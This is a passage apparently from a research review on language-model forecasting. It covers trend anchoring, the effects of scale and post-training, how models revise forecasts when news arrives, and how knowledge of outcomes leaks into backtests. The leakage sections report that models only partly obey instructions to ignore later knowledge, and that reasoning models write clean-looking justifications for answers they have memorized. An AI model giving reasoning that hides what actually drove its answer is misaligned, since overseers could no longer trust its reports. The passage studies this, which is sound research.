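On measles, the good forecasters had an average CRPS of about 400 weekly cases, while five models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3, exceeded 100,000. Modest errors on every outbreak can't produce an average that high, so these models must have made a few absurdly high forecasts, even though most of their forecasts were too low.

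The low forecasts and the very high ones could both be forms of structural anchoring. Anchoring on this week's count makes a forecast too low if the outbreak keeps growing, while anchoring on the growth rate makes it far too high once the outbreak has peaked. Stronger models appear to shift from anchoring on the count towards anchoring on the growth rate. Lee and colleagues report that on Freeciv treasuries, where growth usually ends in collapse, about half of the outcomes at the two longest horizons fell below the forecasts' 10th percentile, compared with the one in ten expected from calibrated forecasts.

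### Scale and post-training

Merrill and colleagues tried to separate two of the differences between capable and weak models, size and post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, the 70-billion and 405-billion parameter models before and after post-training. They gave each model a plain list of numbers to continue, because models without post-training don't reliably follow instructions. They took ten continuations of each series. The table shows the CRPS at 210 days for 100 simulated epidemics. The trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme series at each end.

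| Model | Median series | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 70B before post-training | 190 | 3,100 |
| 70B after post-training | 230 | 1.1 million |
| 405B before post-training | 680 | 67,000 |
| 405B after post-training | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |

Larger size and post-training each made the forecasts worse, and the larger post-trained model had the worst forecasts. In the smaller model, post-training hardly changed the error on the typical series but increased it more than tenfold on 41 percent of series. In the larger model, post-training increased the error more than tenfold on 63 percent. At 16 days, it caused no such increase in either model.

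Steady growth can produce the largest number in the table, even though it looks like a computing error. A series that grows by 20 percent a day for 210 days multiplies by about 4 × 10¹⁶. The model only has to keep the growth factor roughly constant as it writes one number after another.

On 100 straight-line series, post-training raised the smaller model's error only from 6.0 to 7.3 and left the larger one's at 5.8. Difficulty continuing bare lists of numbers, which post-training doesn't prepare models to do, therefore probably doesn't fully explain the post-trained models' errors on series whose trend breaks. Meta's post-training combines instruction-following, learning from human preferences, safety training and formatting, and the experiment can't show which of them matters. None of them rewards probability forecasts with a scoring rule.

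### Naming the crisis

The models might have done better on the unlabelled series if they had been told what the numbers measured. Merrill and colleagues repeated several tests with the subject named. This removed the reversal for COVID-19 and weakened it for measles, housing and the simulated epidemics. It made no difference for hyperinflation, where an explicit cue about the regime worsened calibration. The improvement on COVID-19 may come from training data about how the pandemic went rather than from better judgment.

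The models could recall the relevant history. Merrill and colleagues asked four models what was happening to each country's economy in the 12 hyperinflation episodes, and 46 of the 48 answers correctly identified the crisis. Both misses were for Indonesia in 1993–97, where the currency collapsed only at the end of the period. Some models mentioned a possible end to the crisis while working out their forecast but still forecast that the trend would continue, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with Brazilian prices.

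More reasoning may not help either. Most models ran with little or no reasoning in the tests on epidemics and prices. When Merrill and colleagues reran three of the most capable ones on 300 measles series with extended reasoning, the models' errors at 16 and 20 weeks changed by less than 5 percent. On Freeciv, the reversal was at least as strong among the 11 models that reasoned at their default settings (−0.56), though with so few models this could be chance.

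A model may hold information that its stated forecast doesn't use. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for forecasting. They trained small models, called probes, to predict outcomes from its internal activity, and the probes were much better calibrated than the model's written forecasts. Part of this advantage may be ordinary recalibration, because the probes were trained on known outcomes. In the same study, removing an influential source from the prompt often changed the forecast but not the written reasoning. The study didn't test trends that break, so it can't show that the models in the hyperinflation test internally represented a better forecast than the one they gave. It does suggest that a written remark about currency reform is weak evidence that the possibility affected the numbers.

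### Newer models and a changed test

Six months later, in November 2026, the same research group got the opposite result. Lee and colleagues tested 24 models, most of them newer, including Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol. More capable models gave better numerical forecasts on Freeciv, where the correlation between capability and forecast quality was +0.59 overall and positive at every horizon. On simulated epidemics, the correlation was +0.75.

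The new models are probably only part of the reason. Ranking just the nine models tested in both studies by their scores on the new Freeciv questions still gives a correlation with capability of about +0.53. Nine models are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that the changes to the test also mattered.

The new Freeciv set leaves out the numerical questions about treasuries, which contributed most to the earlier reversal, and adds questions about captured cities, destroyed cities and wonders (major building projects). It also compares each forecast with a thousand replays of the game, rather than with a single outcome as the earlier test did. The longest horizon is now turn 210 instead of 270, but this can't explain the change, because the earlier correlation was already −0.36 at turn 210.

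The epidemic questions changed even more, because the earlier models were given only 60 numbers, while the newer ones were given a report with the population, the transmission rate and the length of infection. In one of the four simulated outbreaks, nearly 4,000 of the 5,000 people had already caught the disease by the forecast date, so growth was clearly almost over. A forecaster could calculate the rest from the equations. Lee and colleagues did so using only the report, and their calculation beat 17 of the 24 models. The positive correlation therefore shows that stronger models make better use of a stated mechanism, but not how they would handle accelerating growth without one.

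Large errors remained in the new Freeciv test, but mostly in the other direction, with forecasts too low. No more than 25 percent of outcomes should exceed a calibrated 75th percentile, but 56 percent exceeded it at turn 210 in Freeciv, and 82 percent exceeded it at 20 weeks in the old measles data. In a smaller matched comparison, labelling the measles series raised that share from 86 to 92 percent.

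The turn-60 report contains little evidence of what comes next in these games. Most quantities grow strongly after turn 60, and few cities have changed hands by then. Lee and colleagues compared the models with a simple rule that takes the current value and adds the typical change in other games. The rule's error was 0.070, and the best model's was 0.402. The comparison isn't quite fair to the models, which had not seen the other games. Still, a forecaster that has only a snapshot of a calm period will tend to forecast more calm unless it knows how such periods usually end.

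### Volatile markets

Financial volatility gives a simpler example of forecasts that get worse when conditions change. Asaad, Mohajer Hamidi and Bereyhi (2026), in *Regime-Aware Financial Volatility Forecasting via In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, seven days of market returns and asked it to forecast the next day's volatility, measured as the square of that day's return. They called a day turbulent if its volatility reached a level that only a fifth of the days in the training data had reached. These are the average errors for the S&P 500 index of US shares, in units of 0.0001:

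| Method | Calm days | Turbulent days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 0.87 | 5.09 |
| GPT-4o-mini, five random examples | 0.65 | 3.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini, five examples suited to recent conditions | 0.65 | 2.73 |
| HAR (averages volatility over a day, a week and a month) | 0.25 | 4.85 |
| GJR-GARCH (reacts more to falls than to rises) | 0.72 | 3.76 |

When given no examples, the language model had almost six times as much error on turbulent days as on other days. Much of that gap comes from the definition, because a day counts as turbulent only if its volatility turned out to be high. If returns followed a normal distribution that never changed, a forecaster who always predicted the true average volatility would still have about three and a half times as much error on the most volatile fifth of days as on the rest. The standard statistical methods also did much worse on turbulent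 days.

Asaad and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with four statistical methods on the S&P 500. Without examples in its prompt, the model did worse than all four on turbulent days. They attribute this to smooth forecasts that react too little to sudden increases. With five randomly chosen worked examples from the past, the model did better than all four. When the previous three days had been volatile, choosing more of the examples from turbulent days reduced the error further. So at least some of the failure to react came from the prompt, and the researchers could correct it without retraining the model.

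The gains were smaller elsewhere. On the Nasdaq index, the model forecast turbulent days slightly worse than GJR-GARCH when given random examples, and slightly better when given suitable ones. The study also collected only single-number forecasts, without probabilities, so it didn't measure calibration.

### What a yes-or-no reward leaves out

Most of the score-trained models described earlier receive a Brier or log reward for one yes-or-no event per question. In the example with 150 cases, a Brier reward for the question about 120 cases would be 0.12 higher for the bold forecast. The 10 percent chance of 5,000 cases would not affect the reward. The reward is still proper, but it does not train the model to improve the rest of its distribution.

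Adding questions with higher thresholds would help, but less than one might expect. On a question about exceeding 1,000 cases, the cautious forecast gives a probability of 0 and the bold one gives 0.1. If the event doesn't happen, their Brier rewards differ by only 0.01 and their log rewards by about 0.11. A reward based on the CRPS, as in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026), would score each forecast across all thresholds at once.

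Scoring-rule training might also change these errors without any such questions. In the comparison of five scoring rules, it made models give low probabilities far more often. If that shift carried over to numerical forecasts, it could lower the extreme upper percentiles that hurt forecasts so much on treasuries and simulated epidemics. But it would make the measles forecasts worse, because most of them were already too low.

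## Do language models revise forecasts enough when evidence of change arrives?

Studies have found language models revising their forecasts too little, too much and in the wrong direction. Unlike the models that extrapolated trends from bare numbers, the models in the studies below had evidence of change in their prompts. These studies therefore test the second kind of failure, in which a model has the evidence but revises its forecast by the wrong amount. Nearly all of them tested general-purpose models, and only one appears to have measured the size of revisions before and after training on a scoring rule.

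### Headlines and the Metaculus crowd

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared how models and human forecasters revise their forecasts when news arrives. They used yes-or-no questions from Metaculus with at least 100 human forecasts each. They matched each user comment on a question to the article closest in meaning from the preceding week's news, which produced 1,613 pairs of a question and a headline. Each model forecast once from the question alone and once with the headline, and the researchers compared its revision with the crowd's over the same period. They did not judge revisions by the outcome, because good news can rightly raise a forecast from 10 to 20 percent even if the event never happens.

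Yuan and colleagues conclude that language models respond too weakly to news. They tested six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models' forecasts moved the same way as the crowd's (up, down or not at all) in only 22 to 35 percent of cases. When asked only whether a headline should push the forecast up, down or neither, the best model matched the crowd 49 percent of the time. Showing the whole sequence of headlines instead of the latest one made the two larger reasoning models slightly worse.

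Their measurements are too crude to establish that. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not express a revision smaller than about ten percentage points. Yet any movement by the crowd counted as a change, so a model that rightly moved from 41 to 44 percent would have given the same answer twice and been marked wrong. The two measures of revision size are squared differences from the crowd's revision, so they cannot distinguish moving too little from moving too far. The models are also small and old, and the newer ones that Lee and colleagues tested usually revised in the right direction when a new fact mattered.

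### How the starting point limits a revision

Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, object to judging models by how far their forecasts move. In the kind of test they criticise, a model forecasts the same event at four levels of evidence, from none to a full briefing. At each level, researchers record the probability the model gives to the outcome that later occurred. The update slope is the slope of the best-fit straight line through those four values.

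A probability can't exceed 1, so a forecast that starts close to the right answer has little room to improve. If the forecasts never move away from the truth, then

slope ≤ 0.4 × (1 − a₀)

where a₀ is the probability given to the true outcome before any evidence. Take two forecasters and an event that happens:

| Forecaster | Four forecasts | Slope | Highest possible slope | Final Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
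| Starts close | 0.90, 0.92, 0.95, 0.98 | 0.027 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Starts at even odds | 0.50, 0.54, 0.58, 0.62 | 0.040 | 0.20 | 0.144 |

The second forecaster has the steeper slope, although the first is closer to the truth at every level and uses two-thirds of its available room, against a fifth for the second. Even by jumping to certainty, the first could only have tied. (The paper's title mentions calibration, but the limit depends on how close the first forecast is to the outcome. A forecaster that always starts from a correct base rate of 50 percent is perfectly calibrated and has plenty of room.)

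The objection also applies to comparisons with a crowd. If the crowd moves from 40 to 60 percent and a model moves from 58 to 60, the model revises a tenth as much as the crowd, but they end up agreeing. Starting nearer the right answer can't fully explain why the small models revised less than the crowd, though. The average squared distance between model and crowd grew after the news, by 0.021 to 0.024 for every model, and it should have shrunk if that were the whole explanation.

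A fair test of revisions compares changes in odds rather than percentage points, because the same evidence should move a forecast by more or fewer points depending on where it started. News that quadruples the odds should move a forecast of 50 percent to 80 percent, one of 5 percent to 17 percent, and one of 95 percent to just under 99 percent.

Jenkins and Cardei also found that how much models revised their forecasts depended heavily on how the evidence was prepared. They tested seven models on 40 questions from the prediction market Manifold, with briefings written by another language model. When that model had access to the outcome, the average probability that the forecasting models gave to the correct answer rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Without access, it rose only to 0.57. The briefings written with access may have been slanted toward the outcome, or the others may have contained weaker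 evidence. The rise to 0.57 could be too small or exactly right, because nobody knows how much the evidence should have changed the forecasts.

### Caution or anchoring in Prophet Arena

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) presents Prophet Arena, a benchmark built from live markets on the exchange Kalshi. Every model receives the same news sources and current market prices. On markets that resolved yes, the models mostly gave lower probabilities than the market did. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave probabilities near certainty, even when market prices implied them, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed prices more closely. Yang and colleagues describe this as conservatism driven by the sources. But they compared models with the market, not forecasts with and without sources, so something else could be the cause.

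Scoring only the markets that resolved yes also makes cautious forecasts look worse than they are. Suppose 100 markets have a price of 0.95, and 90 of them resolve yes. A model that says 0.90 every time is perfectly calibrated. On the 90 that resolved yes, its Brier score is 0.01, worse than the market's 0.0025. Over all 100, the model scores 0.0900, better than the market's 0.0925.

The full results suggest that some of the caution was sensible. Over 1,367 events, three-quarters of them in sport, GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.069 for the market. Their Brier scores were almost equal, at 0.184 and 0.187. Llama 4 Scout's forecasts are harder to defend. Its ECE of 0.060 was also below the market's, but its Brier score was 0.219, so it would have scored better by copying the market prices in its prompt.

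The timing of the forecasts gives some support to the other explanation. Several leading models were more accurate than the market well before an event resolved, but the market became more accurate than they were in the final hours, as news came in. Slow revision would produce this pattern, but so would traders having fresher news than the search results in the prompt, and the benchmark can't separate the two.

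### Earlier forecasts and the status quo

A better test for anchoring is to give a model a bad forecast and see whether it moves away from it. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 day by day while models maintained forecasts on 330 questions. In one experiment, five models started from the forecasts of the weakest, Qwen3.6 Plus. All five finished below 0, the score for making no forecast, even though they could see that their resolved forecasts were scoring badly. Stronger models had scored above 0 when they started from their own forecasts.

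In another experiment, GPT-5.5 named the right answer on 31.2 percent of questions when it considered each one from scratch the day before it resolved, but on only 24.8 percent when it revised its forecasts throughout the simulation. The gap could be due to anchoring on earlier forecasts or to inattention, since a model managing hundreds of forecasts may never return to some of them. But earlier notes sometimes helped. Without them, models that found only weak or stale news were more likely to lean towards a plausible but unsupported answer.

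*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test, in which keeping notes made little difference to revision. Twelve models forecast 230 events on several dates each. Between the first and last third of an event's life, their average Brier score (maximum 2) fell from 0.670 to 0.606 when they started afresh each time, and from 0.671 to 0.612 when they carried notes forward. The improvement was about ten times as large between dates with the most new evidence as between dates with the least, so the models were responding to news and not just to the passage of time. The market's score improved much more, from 0.597 to 0.438. But traders may have known things that were not in the news archive, and the researchers favored forecast dates on which the market had moved.

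*Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a way to check a model's forecast revisions without knowing the outcomes. If a forecaster uses evidence well, its starting forecast should not predict its next revision. If high forecasts tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, the model is reinforcing its first opinion.

A model might also favor the current state of affairs simply because it is current. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested this with 32 everyday decisions in which models judged how likely one option was to be better for someone than another. Some prompts labelled an option as the status quo, others presented it as the default on a form, and others said an adviser who knew the person's circumstances recommended it. The prompts made clear that the status quo labels and defaults were random. No test confirmed an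 effect of either, in models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, while the advice moved every model's answers by more than five points. Jhang does not take this as proof that the labels have no effect, and the models were judging which option was better, not making forecasts. Still, the results suggest that a model that expects a minister to stay in office is probably not responding to the words "status quo", since real incumbency is evidence and a random label is not.

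The same study suggests that arithmetic is not the main obstacle. The models came close to Bayes' rule when they were given the base rate and a test's accuracy as plain numbers. For example, if 1 percent of cases are positive and a test detects 90 percent of them with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, a positive result should raise the probability to 8.3 percent. In a small follow-up that put the numbers in a story, two weaker models did much worse. GPT-4o-mini was off by 11 points on average and Qwen3-8B by 30. News is harder still, because headlines don't come with a figure for how much more likely they would be if a change were under way.

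### When news makes forecasts worse

A model can also give a headline too much weight. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 150 questions from prediction markets, first without news and then with up to ten snippets published before the question opened. One question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150 percent by the end of June 2025. Without news, one model answered no with 85 percent confidence. After reading that such tariffs were "likely", it answered yes with 65 percent confidence, and was wrong. Its probability for yes rose from 15 to 65 percent, which multiplies the odds by about ten, a large update for speculation about a policy that nobody had yet enacted.

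Karkar and Chopra call this rumour overweighting. In their second example, which they call recency bias, a model was asked whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on 13 June, and it raised its forecast from 34 to 54 percent after reading about record highs. It was wrong again, but the index was near 6,000, so one outcome can't show that 54 percent was unreasonable. In a third case, the news led a model to confuse MATS, an academic program, with a trucking show that has the same initials. The model misidentified the subject, and more willingness to revise would only have made the error worse.

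The effect varied by subject. With 25 questions in each category, these are the percentages of correct answers before and after adding news:

| Model | Finance | Technology | Entertainment | All six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44 → 56 | 68 → 52 | 68 → 56 | 63 → 61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48 → 52 | 64 → 48 | 68 → 40 | 63 → 59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40 → 68 | 72 → 64 | 64 → 44 | 66 → 63 |
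| GPT-5 | 56 → 60 | 68 → 68 | 52 → 56 | 63 → 66 |

The overall changes are three to six questions out of 150, so they could easily be due to chance. News helped all four models on finance and none on technology, which is a more consistent pattern.

The study's calibration figures are less reliable. GPT-4.1 answered 88 percent of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, but its Brier score on them was 0.40. If its probabilities had been above one half whenever it answered "yes" and below one half whenever it answered "no", the score could not have exceeded 0.34. The study probably scored some of the model's confidence in "no" as a probability of "yes".

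### Revisions before and after training on a score

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* comes closest to showing how scoring-rule training affects the way models revise their forecasts. It tests models on biological hypotheses, such as whether a drug lowers a gene's activity in a certain cancer cell line. A model sees up to 16 results from related experiments, added one at a time, and gives a probability after each. The researchers tested Qwen3-30B before and after training with a Brier reward, and also tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

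They measured each revision as a change in odds and compared it with how much more often the hypothesis turned out to be true after such a revision. A summary number, β, is 1 if revisions are the right size on average and below 1 if they are too large. For example, if β is 0.5 and a model raises its odds tenfold, from 50 to 91 percent, the evidence justified raising them only by the square root of ten, a factor of about 3.2, to 76 percent. They compared only revisions with similar starting forecasts, which largely avoids the objection about room to move.

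The models tended to revise their forecasts too much. The version of Qwen3 trained to state a probability without first reasoning came closest to revising by the right amount. It was also the only kind of model that did not give too much weight to broad summaries only loosely related to the hypothesis. But even the trained models gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work in the same way. Training can therefore improve the average size of revisions while still leaving a model underreacting to particular kinds of evidence.

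Among models that forecast news, *AlphaBet* comes closest to being trained to revise, because it is trained on forecasts from several dates for each event. Ye and colleagues argue that earlier methods give a model no signal about how its forecasts should change over time. A model that gives the right probability on every date also revises by the right amount, and *AlphaBet* did better than a version trained on one date per event. But a better average score could come from better first forecasts and the same poor revisions, so it doesn't show that *AlphaBet* learned to revise. The training experiment in *Forecast-Dojo* can't show that training on a scoring rule teaches revision either, because it taught a small model to imitate a larger one's research and did not use a scoring rule as the reward.

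Another approach is to reward the revised belief directly. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training in which the reward is highest when the model's stated belief equals the correct probability given the evidence. This method requires problems where researchers can calculate that probability, which they can't do for a ceasefire or an election.

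Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after comparison of revisions on news questions or across a regime change. The biology result may not carry over to either. Its training and test questions came from the same kinds of experiment, so a given piece of evidence deserved about the same weight in both. After a regime change, the same evidence may deserve a different weight, and a model that had learned to revise correctly under the old conditions would then revise by the wrong amount.

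## How does knowledge of the outcome enter tests on past events?

The cleanest way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and score the answers once the outcomes are known. This can take months or years, and by then newer models have often replaced the one being tested. Researchers therefore usually use retrodictive evaluation, or backtesting, in which a model makes forecasts about resolved events as if it were making them at an earlier date. This risks temporal leakage, where information from after that date reaches the model and improves its score.

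A backtest is safest with questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff, but each new model leaves fewer of them. Paleka and colleagues point out that cutoffs now fall closer to release dates and that developers replace models sooner. The remaining questions also have short horizons, and success over a few weeks may not carry over to longer forecasts. Comparing several models requires questions that resolved after the latest of their cutoffs, which leaves fewer still. A few months of news may contain no regime change, so researchers testing forecasts of change have a reason to use older events, which may be in the models' training data.

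### Outcomes in the training text

A model can learn an outcome without seeing the question. Suppose a researcher asks a model, as of January 2023, whether a country will enter a recession by the end of the year, and the model's training text runs to mid-2024. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) explains that later events both settle the answer and shape what people write afterwards, and the model trains on that writing. An article might report the recession or only mention layoffs that point to one. Either way, the model has evidence that no forecaster had in January 2023.

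Even if a test uses only questions from after a model's stated cutoff, the model's training data may include some of the outcomes. Developers publish cutoffs to warn users when a model's information may be out of date, and a cutoff may not cover user feedback collected later. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no record of a meeting. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November, in San Francisco. This answer may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. A model's release date is a safer boundary, because the model's weights normally don't change after release.

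Training text can also contain other people's forecasts. For example, Manifold users have been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that matches the crowd on such a question may be copying forecasts from its training text.

### Search results from after the date

Many forecasting systems search the web and use a date filter to exclude later pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group of atomic-bomb survivors, and limited the results to January–September 2024, they got a page dated 14 January that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.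 Even if these pages contain nothing written after the date, the search engine ranks them using present-day knowledge of what turned out to matter, so the selection itself is a clue that checking each page for later facts would not catch.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date filters fail by running searches for 393 resolved Metaculus questions and excluding pages dated after each question opened. For a question on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a missile database first published in 2017 but updated with launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A timeline of conflict between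 the United States and Iran answered a question about a war by 2024, because it ran to 2025 and listed no war.

| Share of questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| gives strong evidence of the outcome | 71% | 81% |
| directly reveals the outcome | 41% | 55% |

A language model made these judgments. On a sample of 134 pages, its scores matched human scores 76 percent of the time, and most disagreements were between neighboring levels of severity.

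El Lahib and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after the model's training cutoff. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only pages that leaked nothing about the outcome, about the same as with no pages (0.244). With only pages that gave strong evidence of the answer or the answer itself, the score was 0.108. This difference shows how large the effect can get rather than its usual size, because the researchers picked questions for which the search had revealed the answer, and a real system would see the revealing pages mixed in with dozens of others.

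Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of archived news rather than search engines when they built their training questions, because leaks would have contaminated the training as well as the tests. The publication dates stated in such archives can also be wrong. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) relied on the date of collection instead, because its news pages, collected between June 2024 and September 2025, had stated publication dates ranging from 1995 to 2029.

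### Questions that only hindsight would ask

In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. Paleka and colleagues imagine a researcher using this question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if she had died. A model that knows the date of the test can work out the answer without knowing anything about her health.

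Real datasets also contain questions whose early resolution reveals the answer. Halawi and colleagues collected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved by January 2024 only if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in this dataset had resolved early and needed no forecasting. The same was true of at least 10 percent of the questions in another dataset.

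This kind of selection makes honest forecasts look miscalibrated. Suppose a careful analyst gives each such war a 40 percent chance. If the dataset includes only wars that have already broken out, each forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36, while a forecast of 100 percent gets a perfect score of 0. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions whose answer researchers could have confirmed by now, whatever it turned out to be.

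Questions written from later news can also give away their answers. One dataset asks whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, so the odd detail suggests that it happened. To see how much the wording gives away, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on such questions, without any news. It answered up to 80 percent of later four-option questions correctly, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It did little better than guessing on questions written by people, scoring 55 percent on Metaculus and 59 percent on Manifold. Turtel and colleagues reduced this risk in *Future-as-Label* by writing questions only from articles published before the forecast date.

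Hindsight also removes questions from a test. If a company shuts down in early 2025, newspapers soon stop writing about it, so nobody generates a question about its third-quarter revenue. That question would have been reasonable in 2024, and the answer turned out to be zero. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance and found that only 1.2 percent discussed the exclusion of failed companies, while 26.8 percent discussed leakage of future information. In the missing questions, the status quo ended, so a test without them favors forecasters who assume that things will go on as before.

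### Outcomes that reveal other outcomes

Training questions can reveal the answers to other questions from the same period. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a model trains on who won an election and later gets a question about who will win the primaries. The election winner must have been one of the nominees, so the first answer reveals part of the second. This can also happen when the second question is in the test set, and it could have happened in the Mantic study, whose test quarter lay inside the training period. Sorting the questions by date prevents later outcomes from revealing earlier ones, but the model still learns earlier outcomes before it reaches later questions, so it trains only on short-range forecasting.

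Choosing whichever of several models did best on one past period also uses that period's outcomes. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a series of coin flips. A hidden fair coin decides whether every flip has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads.

| Forecast of heads on every flip | Average log score if heads are likelier | Average log score if tails are likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 |
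| 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 |

Before the series starts, one half is the correct probability for each flip and has the best expected score. Yet in a long series, one of the two overconfident forecasters will almost certainly win. An overconfident forecaster can win in the same way on a test whose questions all depend on one election.

### Why training has the same problem

A scoring rule gives a forecast from memory the same reward as an identical forecast from reasoning. Suppose the evidence available before an event supported a 30 percent chance, but the model has memorized that the event happened. A forecast of 30 percent receives a Brier reward of −0.49, while one of 100 percent receives 0. The rule is still proper because it rewards the model for reporting the probability it actually assigns, which is 100 percent when it has memorized the outcome.

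Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, argue that a model trained on questions whose outcomes it already knows has little incentive to search for evidence or reason about it. The model may also learn to be confident in general. Suppose it learns to give 95 percent to whichever answer first seems right, and that answer is right 70 percent of the time on new questions. Its expected Brier score on those questions would be 0.27, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50 percent. A model that distinguished memories from guesses would avoid this. Lee, Yang and colleagues offer a general argument but no experiment, so the size of the effect is unknown.

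Training only on events after the cutoff prevents the model from recalling outcomes but leaves a short period to learn from. Lee, Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to forecast economic indicators during a boom and then does badly in a recession.

They suggest two ways to use older events. One is to ask about things models have memorized poorly, such as comparisons. In a study they describe, existing systems did no better than chance at predicting which of two research ideas would perform better on a benchmark, even though the systems had information about the individual papers. After training on 7,000 such pairs, a model was right on 77 percent of pairs from after its cutoff. Nobody has shown that this kind of practice improves forecasting in general.

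The other suggestion is to invent news in which events turned out differently, such as a failed Starship launch in place of the successful one in March 2024. Remembering the real launch would then not help. A model's own forecasts would guide which events to alter and when the invented story should depart from the real one, to keep the overall frequencies realistic. If that model gives breaks too little probability, the invented history could contain too few of them.

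### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

An easier approach is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this in January 2026 with nine models and about 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest model cutoff, so every model could have learned the answers. The other 276 had resolved after the latest cutoff, so none could. The models forecast every question with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023.

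Without the instruction, the average Brier score was about 0.11 on the older questions and about 0.24 on the newer ones. The instruction closed 48 percent of the gap. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91 percent, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. If so, contamination is worst in tests on past wars and elections, the events researchers would most like to use to study forecasts of change.

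Three of the nine models had gone through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Their written reasoning contained slightly fewer references to later events, but their gaps were larger:

| With the instruction | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Gap when answering directly | 0.086 | 0.064 |
| Gap when asked to reason first | 0.097 | 0.067 |
| Reasoning with no later facts | 98.8% | 98.2% |
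| Reasoning without logical errors | 99.4% | 96.7% |

Reasoning that shows no sign of leaked knowledge is therefore poor evidence that the forecast didn't rely on any. Li and colleagues think reinforcement learning teaches models to construct acceptable arguments for answers they have memorized. The reasoning models may also have memorized more, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

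The newer questions might have been harder for reasons unrelated to memory, so Li and colleagues checked human forecasts from the first two weeks of each question. These scored almost the same on both sets (0.232 and 0.243). They also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, which could have been trained on the outcomes, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was in September, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions where neither model could have been trained on the outcomes, so DeepSeek's advantage doesn't come from being more skilled overall, though its more recent background knowledge may explain part of it.

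The design may somewhat overstate how badly the instruction fails. A model that fully obeyed it would forecast the older questions at most about 16 months ahead and the newer ones two years or more ahead. The longer horizon alone would probably make the newer questions harder, so some of the remaining 52 percent may not be due to leaked knowledge.

### Checking each claim

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) describes TimeSPEC, a system that checks when the claims behind a model's forecast became public. The model first searches with a date filter and drafts a forecast with its reasons. A checker splits the reasons into single factual claims and looks up the date each became public. If any claim is too recent, the model searches again and writes a new draft, which also goes through the checker. The final step produces a forecast from only the question and the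 claims that passed.

To measure leakage, they estimate how much each claim contributes to the forecast and then calculate what share of the total comes from claims that are too recent. If three claims have weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 and only the first is too recent, leakage is 50 percent. They tested three models on 1,942 older questions, whose outcomes the models could have learned in training, and 827 newer ones, whose outcomes they could not. These are the results for Qwen3.5-35B:

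| Method | Leakage, older questions | Leakage, newer questions | Brier score, older questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date instruction | 5.2% | 0.6% | 0.195 |
| Date instruction and self-review | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.201 |
| Date-limited search | 13.1% | 16.7% | 0.146 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8% | 3.7% | 0.161 |

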